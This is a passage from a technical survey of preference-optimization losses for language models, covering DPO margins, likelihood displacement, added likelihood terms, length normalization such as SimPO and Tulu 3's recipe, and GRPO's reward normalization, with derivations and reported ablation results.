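A margin could be derived from a model in which annotators can declare ties. For $\gamma>0$, the two probabilities $\sigma(u-\gamma)$ and $\sigma(-u-\gamma)$ sum to less than 1, and the remainder can be read as the probability of a tie. At $u=0$ and $\gamma=1$, that probability is 46%. But the likelihood would then need a term for ties, and ordinary preference datasets contain no ties.

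If each pair has one label, the loss has no finite optimal gap for the margin to shift, so the margin only makes the gradient shrink later. At $u=3$ the weight on the pair is 0.05 without a margin and 0.12 with $\gamma=1$. Margins can also differ between pairs. The reference policy in DPO already provides such a margin, because the policy's log-probability difference has to exceed the reference's. *AIPO* (2024) enlarges this margin by a fixed proportion, so the policy needs a larger difference on pairs that the reference already ranks correctly.

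Label smoothing can be derived as the expected loss when a recorded label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. It suits data with one label per pair, where it gives the loss a finite minimum. In the two-response example with every label favouring $a$ and $\beta=0.5$, smoothing at $\varepsilon=0.1$ stops the policy's probability of $a$ at 0.95. In data with many labels per pair, smoothing does not undo random label flips, because the flips have already shrunk the observed gap and smoothing shrinks it again.

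### How both probabilities can fall

Neither change alters the fact that only the difference between the two responses enters the loss. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, work out what one small step does to the chosen response's probability. In logarithms, with $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities and $\eta$ for the learning rate, the result is

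$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big).$$

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The chosen response becomes less likely whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This can happen because responses share parameters. If each response had its own adjustable logit, $\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l$ would equal $1-\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, which is never negative.

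Suppose a model answers "No", "Never" or "Yes" with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and training can change only one number $s$, which makes answers more affirmative. Raising $s$ by 1 adds 1 to the logit of "Yes" and subtracts 1 from "No" and 2 from "Never". DPO training to prefer "No" over "Never" raises $s$, since that widens the gap between them:

| $s$ | No | Never | Yes | Ratio of No to Never |
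|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.002 | 0.87 | 59 |

The loss falls throughout, and the model learns to say "Yes". (The example also contradicts a corollary of Jian and colleagues, which states that the chosen response always gains probability relative to the rejected one. From $s=1$ to $s=2$, "No" loses 0.38 and "Never" only about 0.02. A small step is sure to widen only the gap in log-probabilities.)

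In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss decreases. They observed it even when they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers, which rules out long responses and conflicts between examples as causes. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it moved mainly to other spellings of the same word.

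For longer responses, displacement is predicted with a score based on hidden embeddings, the vectors that a model computes at each position before producing a token. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses, the score is $H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$, which has the same form as the condition on gradients. When subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs were ranked by score, each higher-scoring subset showed a larger fall in the chosen responses' log-probability. Edit distance, a similarity measure proposed earlier, did not predict the fall.

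Razin and colleagues' most serious case concerns safety training. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each unsafe prompt twice, ranked refusals above compliance, and trained the models on the resulting pairs. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so most of the training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another. DPO has often improved general instruction following, however, and they infer that displacement is often benign there. *AIPO* likewise reports better performance even though the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell.

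### Adding the likelihood of the chosen response

The obvious remedy is to reward the chosen response directly by adding its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, weighted by $\alpha$, which is $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$. In the toy example with $\beta=0.1$, a weight of $\alpha=0.1$ stops the probability of "No" from falling further at 0.68, with "Yes" at 0.27. A weight of 1 keeps "No" at 0.81, but "Never" rises to 0.11, so the preference for "No" over "Never", which training was meant to strengthen, ends up slightly weaker than at the start.

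Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, made the term popular for reasoning. They sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem from Llama-2-70B-Chat, paired correct solutions with wrong ones, trained on the pairs, and repeated the process with the new model. The first round gives the ablation:

| Training | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions only | 65.2 |
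| DPO | 61.8 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the chosen solutions | 60.3 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1 |

Accuracy reached 81.6% after four rounds. On the same pairs, adding the term raised accuracy by eleven points, a large gain that fine-tuning beforehand did not reproduce. Without the term, the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during training. Fine-tuning alone made both the chosen and rejected solutions more likely.

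Pang and colleagues divide the likelihood term by the response's length and set $\alpha=1$, which makes the term much weaker than that weight suggests. For a 200-token solution, it adds 0.005 to the coefficient on each token's log-probability, while DPO at $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of zero contributes 0.05. The likelihood term exceeds DPO's contribution only once the margin passes about 2.9, when DPO's gradient is close to zero. *AIPO* adopted the same length-normalized term to stabilize training, citing Pang and colleagues and Meta's Llama 3 as precedents.

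In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, adding the likelihood term to training on the full dataset prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates more than adding the term did.

### The term as protection against over-optimization

At this stage the likelihood term had a motivation but no derivation. Liu and colleagues supplied one in 2024. Their starting point is that a finite dataset is consistent with many reward functions, so a cautious developer should want a policy that does well even under an unfavourable one:

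$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r)\Big\}.$$

The response $y$ comes from the policy, $y'$ from a fixed baseline policy, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the data. $\eta$ now denotes the weight on caution. The policy no longer benefits from a reward function that scores unseen responses highly without evidence, because the inner minimization selects a function that fits the data equally well and scores those responses lower.

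Three steps turn this into a trainable loss:

1. Swap the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward, the best policy is then the familiar $\pi_r\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$.
2. Substitute it. The expected reward minus the KL penalty becomes $\beta\log Z_r(x)$, which leaves $\eta\,\mathbb{E}[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y')]$ plus the data loss.
3. Replace the reward with the implicit reward. The bracket becomes $-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}$, and the reference part is constant.

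The result is the DPO loss plus $-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)]$. If the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, the added term is the likelihood term. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). Their example has three responses and one comparison, in which $a$ beats $b$. DPO's loss is minimal whenever $b$ has probability zero, even if half the probability goes to a worthless third response that nobody compared. With the added term, only the policy that always answers $a$ is optimal.

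The guarantee says that RPO's expected reward comes close to that of any policy the data cover well. Its assumptions match practice unevenly:

| Assumption | In practice |
|---|---|
| Labels follow Bradley-Terry, and the true reward is bounded and lies in the model class | As doubtful as for DPO |
| The set of reward functions is compact and close enough to convex for the swap | True for suitable linear rewards, not generally for a neural network |
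| The data cover the baseline and the policy one hopes to match | Chosen responses cover the baseline; the rest is unknown |
| $\eta$ and $\beta$ shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ pairs | Developers tune them |
| Training finds the exact minimum | One or two passes over the data |

The bound is also loose. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the dataset has 60,000 pairs, the coverage coefficient is 1, and the model class's complexity term (a logarithm) is 100, the bound permits a shortfall of 0.69 out of a maximum of 1, before adding the part that depends on the KL divergence. The complexity term for a 7-billion-parameter network is presumably far higher than 100.

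Even so, this re-derivation implies that the weight $\eta\beta$ should fall in proportion to $1/N$, so ten times as much data calls for a tenth of the weight. Nobody used this implication to find the term, and a sweep over dataset sizes could test it. The theory also covers Pang and colleagues' division by length, which amounts to choosing a baseline and a mix of prompts that favour short responses.

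The likelihood term protects against responses missing from the comparisons, but it does not prevent overconfidence in the responses the comparisons include. When every label favours $a$ in the two-response example, the likelihood term also pushes the policy towards $a$, and the policy still moves past the optimum of the KL objective.

Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two 7-billion-parameter models, with $\eta$ set to 0.005. The chosen responses kept a notably higher log-probability than under DPO. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's in 56% of 150 comparisons for one model and 54% for the other, but chance could produce these differences. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.15% to 23.28% for one model and from 15.36% to 15.51% for the other. Pang and colleagues found far larger gains on mathematics, where the chosen answers were known to be correct and so were better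 targets for imitation.

### Later repairs

DPO-Positive (Pal et al., 2024) subtracts $\beta\lambda\max\big(0,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\big)$ from the margin inside the sigmoid. This penalty applies only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference policy. Unlike label smoothing, it has no derivation of its own. The penalty also moves the optimum when labels disagree, since some chosen responses ought to become less likely. With 73/27 labels, $\beta=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, the two-response example settles at 0.44 instead of 0.65.

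Jian and colleagues' bilevel method, from July 2025, treats fine-tuning as a constraint on preference training. It splits the parameters into the backbone model and small trainable adapters, and penalizes the amount by which the SFT loss exceeds the lowest value the backbone could reach with the adapters fixed. That lowest value doesn't depend on the backbone's current parameters, so for the backbone the penalty is just the likelihood term. For the adapters, the penalty's gradient is a difference between two similar quantities that largely cancel, so DPO does most of their training.

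On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 44.3% after fine-tuning, 35.4% after fine-tuning and then DPO, and 49.3% with the bilevel method. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 50.5%, 49.6% and 54.4%. Adding an ordinary likelihood term to DPO helped modestly on GSM8K but not consistently on UltraFeedback, and the bilevel method beat this combination on both. As the penalty's weight increased, accuracy rose and then dipped slightly. A second penalty, on the relative size of the two gradients, made little difference at any weight. The largest model trained had 3 billion parameters.

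Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, published in May 2026, weaken the push against the rejected response instead. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) writes DPO's update as a positive part and a negative part that share one detached weight. Gate-DPO multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a further detached factor $q$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks as the rejected response's token probabilities fall. The update direction is then

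$$g_w-q\,g_l=q\,(g_w-g_l)+(1-q)\,g_w,$$

a weaker DPO step plus a likelihood step on the chosen response. The method is therefore an adaptive version of the older remedy. Because the factor also sits inside the sigmoid, it keeps the loss from saturating early, much as a margin does.

They trained Pythia-410M on Anthropic HH and measured changes in log-probability from the fine-tuned model:

| Method | Chosen–rejected gap | Chosen | Unrelated text |
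|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO (squared loss with a finite target gap) | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gate-DPO, average token probability | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, lowest tenth of tokens | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

The likelihood of chosen responses rose under gating in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The effect of plain DPO varied. On LLaMA-7B, it barely changed the likelihood of chosen responses on one dataset and raised it on the other. The appendix also lists DPO's change for Pythia-410M as −4.84 instead of −11.90, in a sweep described as using the same training budget.

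Mouiche and Bahi argue that the push against a rejected response should weaken only when that response is already improbable. Their ablations don't establish this. In the threshold sweep for the average-probability gate, the chosen responses' gain kept growing as the gate weakened the push on more pairs, from 3.50 at the default threshold to 5.79 at the highest. The token-based gate never falls below 0.44 and averages about 0.6 in training. The paper doesn't include a run with this gate fixed at 0.6 for every pair, which would show whether adapting it matters.

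The evidence on answer quality is even weaker. Gated models won between 52.0% and 68.7% of comparisons in all 32 settings, but each setting used the same 30 prompts, judged twice. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of judgements out of 60. Many of the small models' answers, with or without gating, were repetition loops.

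## Dividing log-probabilities by response length

DPO's derivation yields a difference between two summed log-ratios, but many training runs use per-token averages instead. Length-normalized DPO divides each implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ ($\beta$ times the log-ratio of policy to reference) by the number of tokens, $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\Big)\Big].$$

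Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also drop the reference policy and add a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)\Big].$$

Let $m$ be the expression inside the sigmoid in either loss. The reference policy and the margin are constants, so both gradients have the same form:

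$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\Big(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big)\Big].$$

DPO gives every token in a pair the same coefficient, so the longer response has more total weight. Dividing each response's log-probability by its length gives the two responses equal total weight, so each token in the longer one counts for less.

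### A pair that sums and averages rank differently

Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens with a log-ratio of 0.02 each, and the rejected one has 400 tokens with 0.01 each. The log-ratios sum to 2 and 4, so DPO's implicit reward ranks the rejected response higher, while averaging them over tokens gives 0.02 and 0.01 and ranks the chosen response higher.

| | DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | Normalized, $\beta=0.1$ | Normalized, $\beta=5$ |
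|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.2 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Weight on the pair | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| Coefficient on each chosen token | 0.055 | 0.0005 | 0.0244 |
| Coefficient on each rejected token | 0.055 | 0.0001 | 0.0061 |

If the annotator had preferred the other response, the sums would be right and the averages wrong, so the example doesn't show that averages are the better score. But averaging does remove one way to lower the loss without learning anything about quality. Suppose training raises the log-ratio of every token in the data by 0.01. On a pair with a 400-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected one, the difference between the sums grows by 3, while the difference between the averages doesn't change. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter model on 647 pairs, normalizes by length because length alone would otherwise be enough to get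 447 of them right.

### Why β has to grow

At $\beta=0.1$, the normalized margin reaches 1 only when the average log-ratios differ by 10, or a factor of 22,000 in probability per token. No realistic policy differs that much, so the weight stays near one half on every pair and the loss never levels off. At $\beta=5$, a difference of 0.2 per token is enough to reach a margin of 1.

If both responses have length $L$, the normalized loss with coefficient $\beta$ is exactly DPO with coefficient $\beta/L$. The coefficient should therefore grow roughly in proportion to response length, and the published values fit this. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac et al., 2024) reports the best results at $\beta=0.1$ with sums and $\beta=3$ with averages, a factor of 30, for summaries of roughly 50 tokens. (The main text gives the factor as ten, which doesn't match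 the values in the appendix.) *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) uses $\beta=0.005$ without normalization and $\beta=2$ with it, a factor of 400, for responses averaging about 360 tokens.

SimPO's coefficient is usually between 2.0 and 2.5, though a later experiment uses 10. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly documented models, settles on 5 for length-normalized DPO and lists it as the "KL penalty coefficient". For 300-token responses, this corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.017 in standard DPO, which is looser than DPO's default of 0.1, even though 5 is fifty times as large as that default.

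### The policy that the normalized loss seeks

Rescaling $\beta$ can't make the two losses equivalent when lengths differ. The policy they seek is different too, and a short calculation shows how. Assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward $r$, that the comparisons link all responses to a prompt, and that the policy fits every preference probability exactly. Assume also a cap on response length. The normalized implicit reward must then equal $r$ up to a constant $\lambda$ for each prompt:

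$$\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-\lambda,\qquad \pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{|y|\,(r(x,y)-\lambda)}{\beta}\Big).$$

In DPO, the constant factors out as $1/Z(x)$. When log-probabilities are divided by response length, the constant $\lambda$ is multiplied by the length of each response, so it stays in the exponent. The sum of the response probabilities always falls as $\lambda$ rises, so exactly one value of $\lambda$ makes them sum to one.

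To find what this policy maximizes, hold $\lambda$ at that value and treat $|y|(r-\lambda)$ as the reward in the ordinary KL objective. The algebra that solved the original objective gives

$$\max_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[|y|(r-\lambda)\big]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}=\beta\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{|y|(r-\lambda)}{\beta}\Big)=0,$$

because the sum is one. Only the policy above attains the maximum. Every policy therefore satisfies $\mathbb{E}[|y|r]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\le\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[|y|]$, and dividing by the expected length gives

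$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[|y|\,r]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[|y|]}\le\lambda,$$

with equality only at the same policy. The normalized loss thus seeks the policy that maximizes the left-hand side, and $\lambda$ is the best value it can reach.

This objective averages the reward over tokens, whereas the original averages it over responses. If a token is drawn at random from everything the policy writes in answer to a prompt, the first term is the expected reward of the response containing that token. The second term is the KL divergence per token. If all responses have length $L$, the objective is the original one with $\beta$ replaced by $\beta/L$.

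The target policy isn't neutral about length. Take three responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, and set $\beta=100$ to keep the numbers moderate:

| Response | Tokens | Reward | Probability under the target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, good | 100 | 1 | 36.8% |
| Long, good | 400 | 1 | 49.6% |
| Short, bad | 100 | 0 | 13.5% |

Annotators like the two good responses equally, and DPO's optimum would keep them equally likely at any $\beta$. The normalized target makes the longer one more likely, because their reward exceeds $\lambda$ (here 0.90) and the length multiplies the excess. Among equally bad responses, it lowers the probability of the longer one more. People usually adopt length normalization to curb long answers, so nobody justified it by this effect.

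Grinsztajn and colleagues derive the same policy in another way. They replace each response's probability under the reference policy with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, solve the usual objective with the result as the reference, and then undo the replacement. Their formula for this last step raises each probability to the power $|y|$ and rescales, but ordinary rescaling doesn't invert the replacement because the constant also has to be raised to the power $|y|$, which gives the $\lambda$ in the exponent.

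### Can averaging correct biased labels?

Malladi defends dividing by length differently in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (2024). Language models often supply the preference labels, and they tend to favour long responses. If the labelling model's reward is $|y|\,r^*$, where $r^*$ is the reward the developer wants, then using the average log-probability to represent $r^*$ seems to remove the length factor. Malladi calls the argument "hand-wavy" and acknowledges working backwards from the method.

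Dividing by length does not correct length bias when the model fits the preference labels perfectly. If the labels follow Bradley-Terry with the biased reward, the fitted averages reproduce that reward, including its bias, and the target policy multiplies it by length a second time. Any correction has to come from training that stops short of a perfect fit, as it usually does in practice. Closing off the shortcut could matter there, but the derivation does not cover that case.

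Malladi also connects the averages to reinforcement learning that maximizes average reward, and notes that in DPO itself, the partition function may be infinite if response length is unbounded. The calculation above avoids this by capping the length.

### A length penalty is a different change

R-DPO, a variant of DPO with a length penalty, keeps the summed log-probabilities and adds $\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ to the margin. At a perfect fit, the implicit reward becomes $r-\alpha|y|$, up to a constant for each prompt. The policy then maximizes the original KL objective with a penalty of $\alpha$ per token, so the derivation still holds with one explicit change to the reward. In the example with three responses, setting $\alpha/\beta=0.001$ would make the long good response 26% less likely than the short one.

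The penalty doesn't depend on the parameters, so it affects only the weight on each pair in the gradient, while normalization changes the coefficient on every token.

In Meng and colleagues' experiments, R-DPO produced shorter answers than DPO in all four settings on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO produced longer answers than DPO in three of the four, but it differs from DPO in more than length normalization.

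### SimPO without a reference policy

Meng and colleagues also drop the reference model, which is a separate change from dividing by length. They justify it by saying that average log-likelihood approximately guides generation. After DPO training, average log-likelihood misranked almost half of the pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. But average log-likelihood guides generation only when a decoder searches for high-scoring text. They generated their AlpacaEval answers by random sampling, which produces a response according to its total probability.

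The same calculation gives SimPO's target policy when $\gamma=0$. The KL term becomes an entropy bonus, and the policy is $\exp(|y|(r-\lambda)/\beta)$, which does not depend on the starting model. This policy can put most of its probability on nonsense, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows far more nonsense strings than sensible ones. If about two tokens make sense at each position and $\beta=2$, this happens unless the reward for nonsense is lower by about 20. At that gap, roughly one judgement in half a billion would favour nonsense.

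SimPO models don't write nonsense, because training starts from a competent model, moves a short way and compares only reasonable answers. Meng and colleagues credit a small learning rate, diverse data and the robustness of language models, and warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while degenerating. Their runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct show how much the learning rate is doing:

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
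|---|---|---|---|
| No SimPO training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| $4\times10^{-7}$ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| $1\times10^{-6}$ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

On Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, changing the learning rate made little difference.

### Ablations with and without a reference

Length normalization matters much more when the loss has no reference policy. At an average of −0.5 per token, the log-probabilities of a 100-token response sum to −50 and those of a 400-token response to −200, a gap much larger than any difference due to quality. Subtracting a reference policy's log-probability removes most of this gap. On held-out responses, Meng and colleagues found a rank correlation between length and average log-likelihood of 0.82 for SimPO without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with it.

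Their 2024 ablations fit this account, and so do two later ones. *AMoPO* (2025) removed length normalization from a method without a reference policy, and Huang and colleagues added it to a version of DPO that weights tokens by the model's attention. The scores are AlpacaEval 2 win rates, and all but *AMoPO*'s are length-controlled.

| Test | Reference policy | Sums (%) | Averages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
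| SimPO, Mistral-Base | No | 11.9 | 21.5 |
| SimPO, Mistral-Instruct | No | 19.1 | 32.1 |
| *AMoPO*, Qwen2.5-7B | No | 40.5 | 58.5 |
| *AMoPO*, Qwen2.5-14B | No | 50.3 | 63.9 |
| DPO, Mistral-Base | Yes | 15.1 | 21.0 |
| DPO, Mistral-Instruct | Yes | 26.8 | 21.7 |
| Attention-weighted DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Yes | 60.8 | 62.0 |

Meng and colleagues attribute the difference between the two DPO rows to the data. The Mistral-Base pairs had a strong length bias, while the chosen and rejected responses in the Mistral-Instruct pairs were of similar length. This explains why normalization didn't help in the second case, but not why it led to a loss of five points. When the two lengths match, normalization only gives each pair its own effective $\beta$, smaller for longer responses, so either that variation or the tuning must have caused the loss.

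A newer result casts doubt on the size of the effect for SimPO. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports length-controlled win rates of 30.5% on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 42.4% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for SimPO without length normalization, compared with 32.1% and 44.7% for full SimPO in the original paper. Comparisons across papers are rough, but a drop of about two points is much smaller than the earlier thirteen. Tuning could explain much of the difference between the two drops, since removing the division while keeping $\beta$ at 2.5 would make the margins hundreds of times larger.

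*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) combines length-normalized DPO with a penalty on changes in the two responses' combined per-token likelihood. The combination achieved a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO on all three models tested, by 0.9 to 3.3 points. Removing the penalty lowered the score, so normalization alone does not account for the whole gain.

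### The Tülu 3 comparison

Length-normalized DPO owes much of its popularity to *Tulu 3*. The team started from an early fine-tuned checkpoint, trained on UltraFeedback and averaged the results over a set of benchmarks:

| Loss | $\beta$ | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 10 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 1 | 52.9 |
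| DPO | 0.1 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 10 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | $1\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 1 | 57.3 |

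The team concluded that only length-normalized DPO improved on the checkpoint, and tuned it further. But they ran the normalized version six times and standard DPO only once. Four of the normalized runs used the same learning rate and number of epochs as the DPO run. They scored between 46.8 and 55.7, and only one of them beat DPO. The best run stopped after one epoch and scored 3.9 points higher than an otherwise identical run that trained for longer, but the table has no one-epoch run for DPO. The comparison was a sensible way to pick a recipe, but it is weak evidence that averaging log-probabilities works better than summing them.

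Other researchers adopted the recipe anyway. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained eight models with length-normalized DPO to compare preference datasets, using $\beta=5$ for all but one model. They did not vary the loss, so their results don't test the effect of length normalization.

### How much the judges' taste for length matters

Most of the other scores come from language models acting as judges, which tend to favour longer answers. AlpacaEval 2 reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for this statistically. The results of Meng and colleagues show what the correction does to SimPO's lead over DPO:

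| Setting | SimPO's answer length relative to DPO's | Raw lead (points) | Length-controlled lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | +26% | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Mistral-Instruct | +21% | 9.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | +13% | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | −3% | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, better preference labels | −11% | 0.0 | 5.5 |

Where SimPO wrote longer answers, length accounts for between a fifth and almost half of its raw lead. In the last row, SimPO leads only after correcting for length. Length can't explain the ablation result on Mistral-Base. Without normalization, SimPO's answers were 26% longer and often repetitive, and they won less often even before the correction.

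When Huang and colleagues normalized their attention-weighted loss by response length, the length-controlled win rate rose slightly, but the raw win rate fell from 58.3% to 55.7%. The Arena-Hard score, which was not corrected for length in these experiments, fell from 52.1% to 44.6%. Shorter answers would produce that pattern, but Huang and colleagues suggest instead that the normalized loss maximizes reward per token at the expense of total reward.

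Grinsztajn and colleagues scored summaries with a reward model and tracked their length throughout training. For the first epoch and a half, averaging log-probabilities gave higher rewards at a given length for both DPO and IPO. By the end of the second epoch, the averaged versions produced longer summaries than the originals, and more of those summaries ended in endless punctuation.

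## Normalizing rewards and losses in group-based reinforcement learning

GRPO also divides by response length, but it applies the division to the loss of each sampled response, not to a score inside a preference model. It also divides by the spread of the group's rewards. To isolate these two steps, leave out clipping and the KL penalty and assume that the samples come from the current policy. For one prompt with $G$ sampled responses, GRPO's update is then

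$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\cdot\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

where $\bar R$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The policy gradient multiplies each $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ by $R_i-b$ alone, with a baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on the response being scored.

### The group mean as a baseline

The group mean does depend on response $i$, because $R_i$ is one of the rewards in the average. The dependence is harmless. Let $b_i$ be the mean of the other $G-1$ rewards. Then

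$$R_i-\bar R=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i-b_i).$$

Subtracting the group mean gives the policy gradient times a constant, because $b_i$, the mean reward of the other responses in the group, is a valid baseline. In groups of 8 the constant is 7/8, which a slightly higher learning rate would offset. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and conclude that the objective should not divide by the standard deviation or the length.

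### What the standard deviation does to the objective

For right-or-wrong rewards, let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers the prompt correctly. The expected reward is $p$, so the policy gradient is $\nabla_\theta p=\mathbb{E}[(R-p)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$. In a very large group, $\bar R$ approaches $p$ and $s$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by $s$ therefore gives

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big).$$

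Davis and Recht derive in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) that GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts instead of the average of $p$, the probability of a correct answer. The weight on $\nabla_\theta p$ is 2 at $p=0.5$, 3.3 at $p=0.9$ and 10 at $p=0.99$. The weight is the same for $p$ and $1-p$, so very hard prompts gain as much weight as very easy ones.

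Real groups often hold 8 or 16 responses, and their weights are much flatter. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the exact update for a group with $k$ right answers. It is $s$ times the difference between the average $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ of the right answers and that of the wrong ones, with $s=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Averaging over $k$ gives a weight of $\mathbb{E}[s]/(p(1-p))$:

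| $p$ | Weight, very large groups | Weight, groups of 8 | Groups of 8, no division by $s$ | Share of groups of 8 that are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.875 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 0.875 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 2.6 | 0.875 | 92% |

A group whose answers are all correct or all wrong contributes nothing, which cancels most of the extra weight. The weight is at most $\sqrt{G-1}$. With a group size of two or three, all mixed groups have the same standard deviation, so dividing by it only changes the step size. Implementations usually add a small constant to $s$ to avoid dividing by zero, and Davis and Recht show that the objective approaches $p$ itself as this constant grows.

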